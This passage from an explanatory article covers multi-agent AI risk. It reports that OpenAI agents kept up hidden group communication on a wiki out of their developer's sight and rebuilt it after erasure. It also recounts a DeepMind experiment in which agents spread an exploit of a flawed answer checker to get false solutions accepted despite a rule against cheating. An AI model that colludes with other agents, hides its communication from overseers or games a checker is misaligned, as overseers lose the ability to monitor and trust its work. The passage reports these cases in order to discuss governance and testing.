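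Anderson argues that attempts to remove such groups will leave the most persistent and secretive ones. OpenAI erased an earlier set of messages on July 6, apparently without noticing them, and agents were communicating again two days later. But these agents came from runs that started after the messages were erased, so they seem to have reinvented the method. This is better evidence of a tendency in the models than of one group surviving. Anderson's concern would be stronger if future models learned from these events in training, and he notes that some OpenAI models had already interacted with the group during training.

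Climate, Food and Ocean would have worldwide goals from the start, given by their principals, so they would not need to drift towards ambitious ones. The part of Anderson's argument about seeking help applies to them directly. None of them could control enough land, money or political influence to reach its goal alone, so each would have a strong reason to recruit the others.

### Responses in law and testing

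The wiki incident prompted demands for companies to report what their agents do. According to the Nightingale report that Clark quotes, OpenAI had learned of the agents' activity on the wiki, and the activity dropped sharply a day later. The public learned of it only because outsiders found it in late August. Fortune (2026) reported that one Democratic politician promised hearings if his party won the House of Representatives in November. Another Democrat, Alex Bores of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the incident proved the need for mandatory rules. OpenAI said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents.

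The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo announced two days before the wiki report, recommends action in five areas. Agents should have standard identities, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible. Developers should test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they fight or collude. Automatic monitoring should be able to contain a problem as fast as agents can cause it. There should also be ways to report incidents before they spread. Liability, insurance and purchasing rules should reward companies that take these precautions.

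These are still proposals, and multi-agent testing is limited. Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent tests in the system cards that developers publish for new models: the simulated vending-machine market and some basic tests of ability in the card for Claude Opus 5. Tests of single agents might reveal a willingness to cheat, but they can't show how a group of a thousand agents would develop.

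Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment that gives some idea of what better reporting might achieve. A hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, with a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted solutions. Their instructions prohibited cheating. After they had solved 37 problems, one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic checker. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get answers accepted for the other 34.

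The researchers classed 9 percent of the agents as exploiters and another 5 percent as converts, which hesitated before they cheated. Some converts gave up on honest work because cheaters kept claiming the problems first. Another 24 percent refused to cheat and protested, reported the flaw or proposed repairs. The remaining 62 percent never noticed. The protests did not stop the cheating, because nobody monitored the complaints channel and the agents could not remove false solutions.

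The contrast with the silent agents at OpenAI is encouraging, but the two groups had different models and tasks, so the reporting channel may not explain the difference. The DeepMind agents that protested also had a clear rule to cite. If Food discovered that a plan would empty a village, it would have no violation to report unless its instructions counted the loss of people's homes as one.
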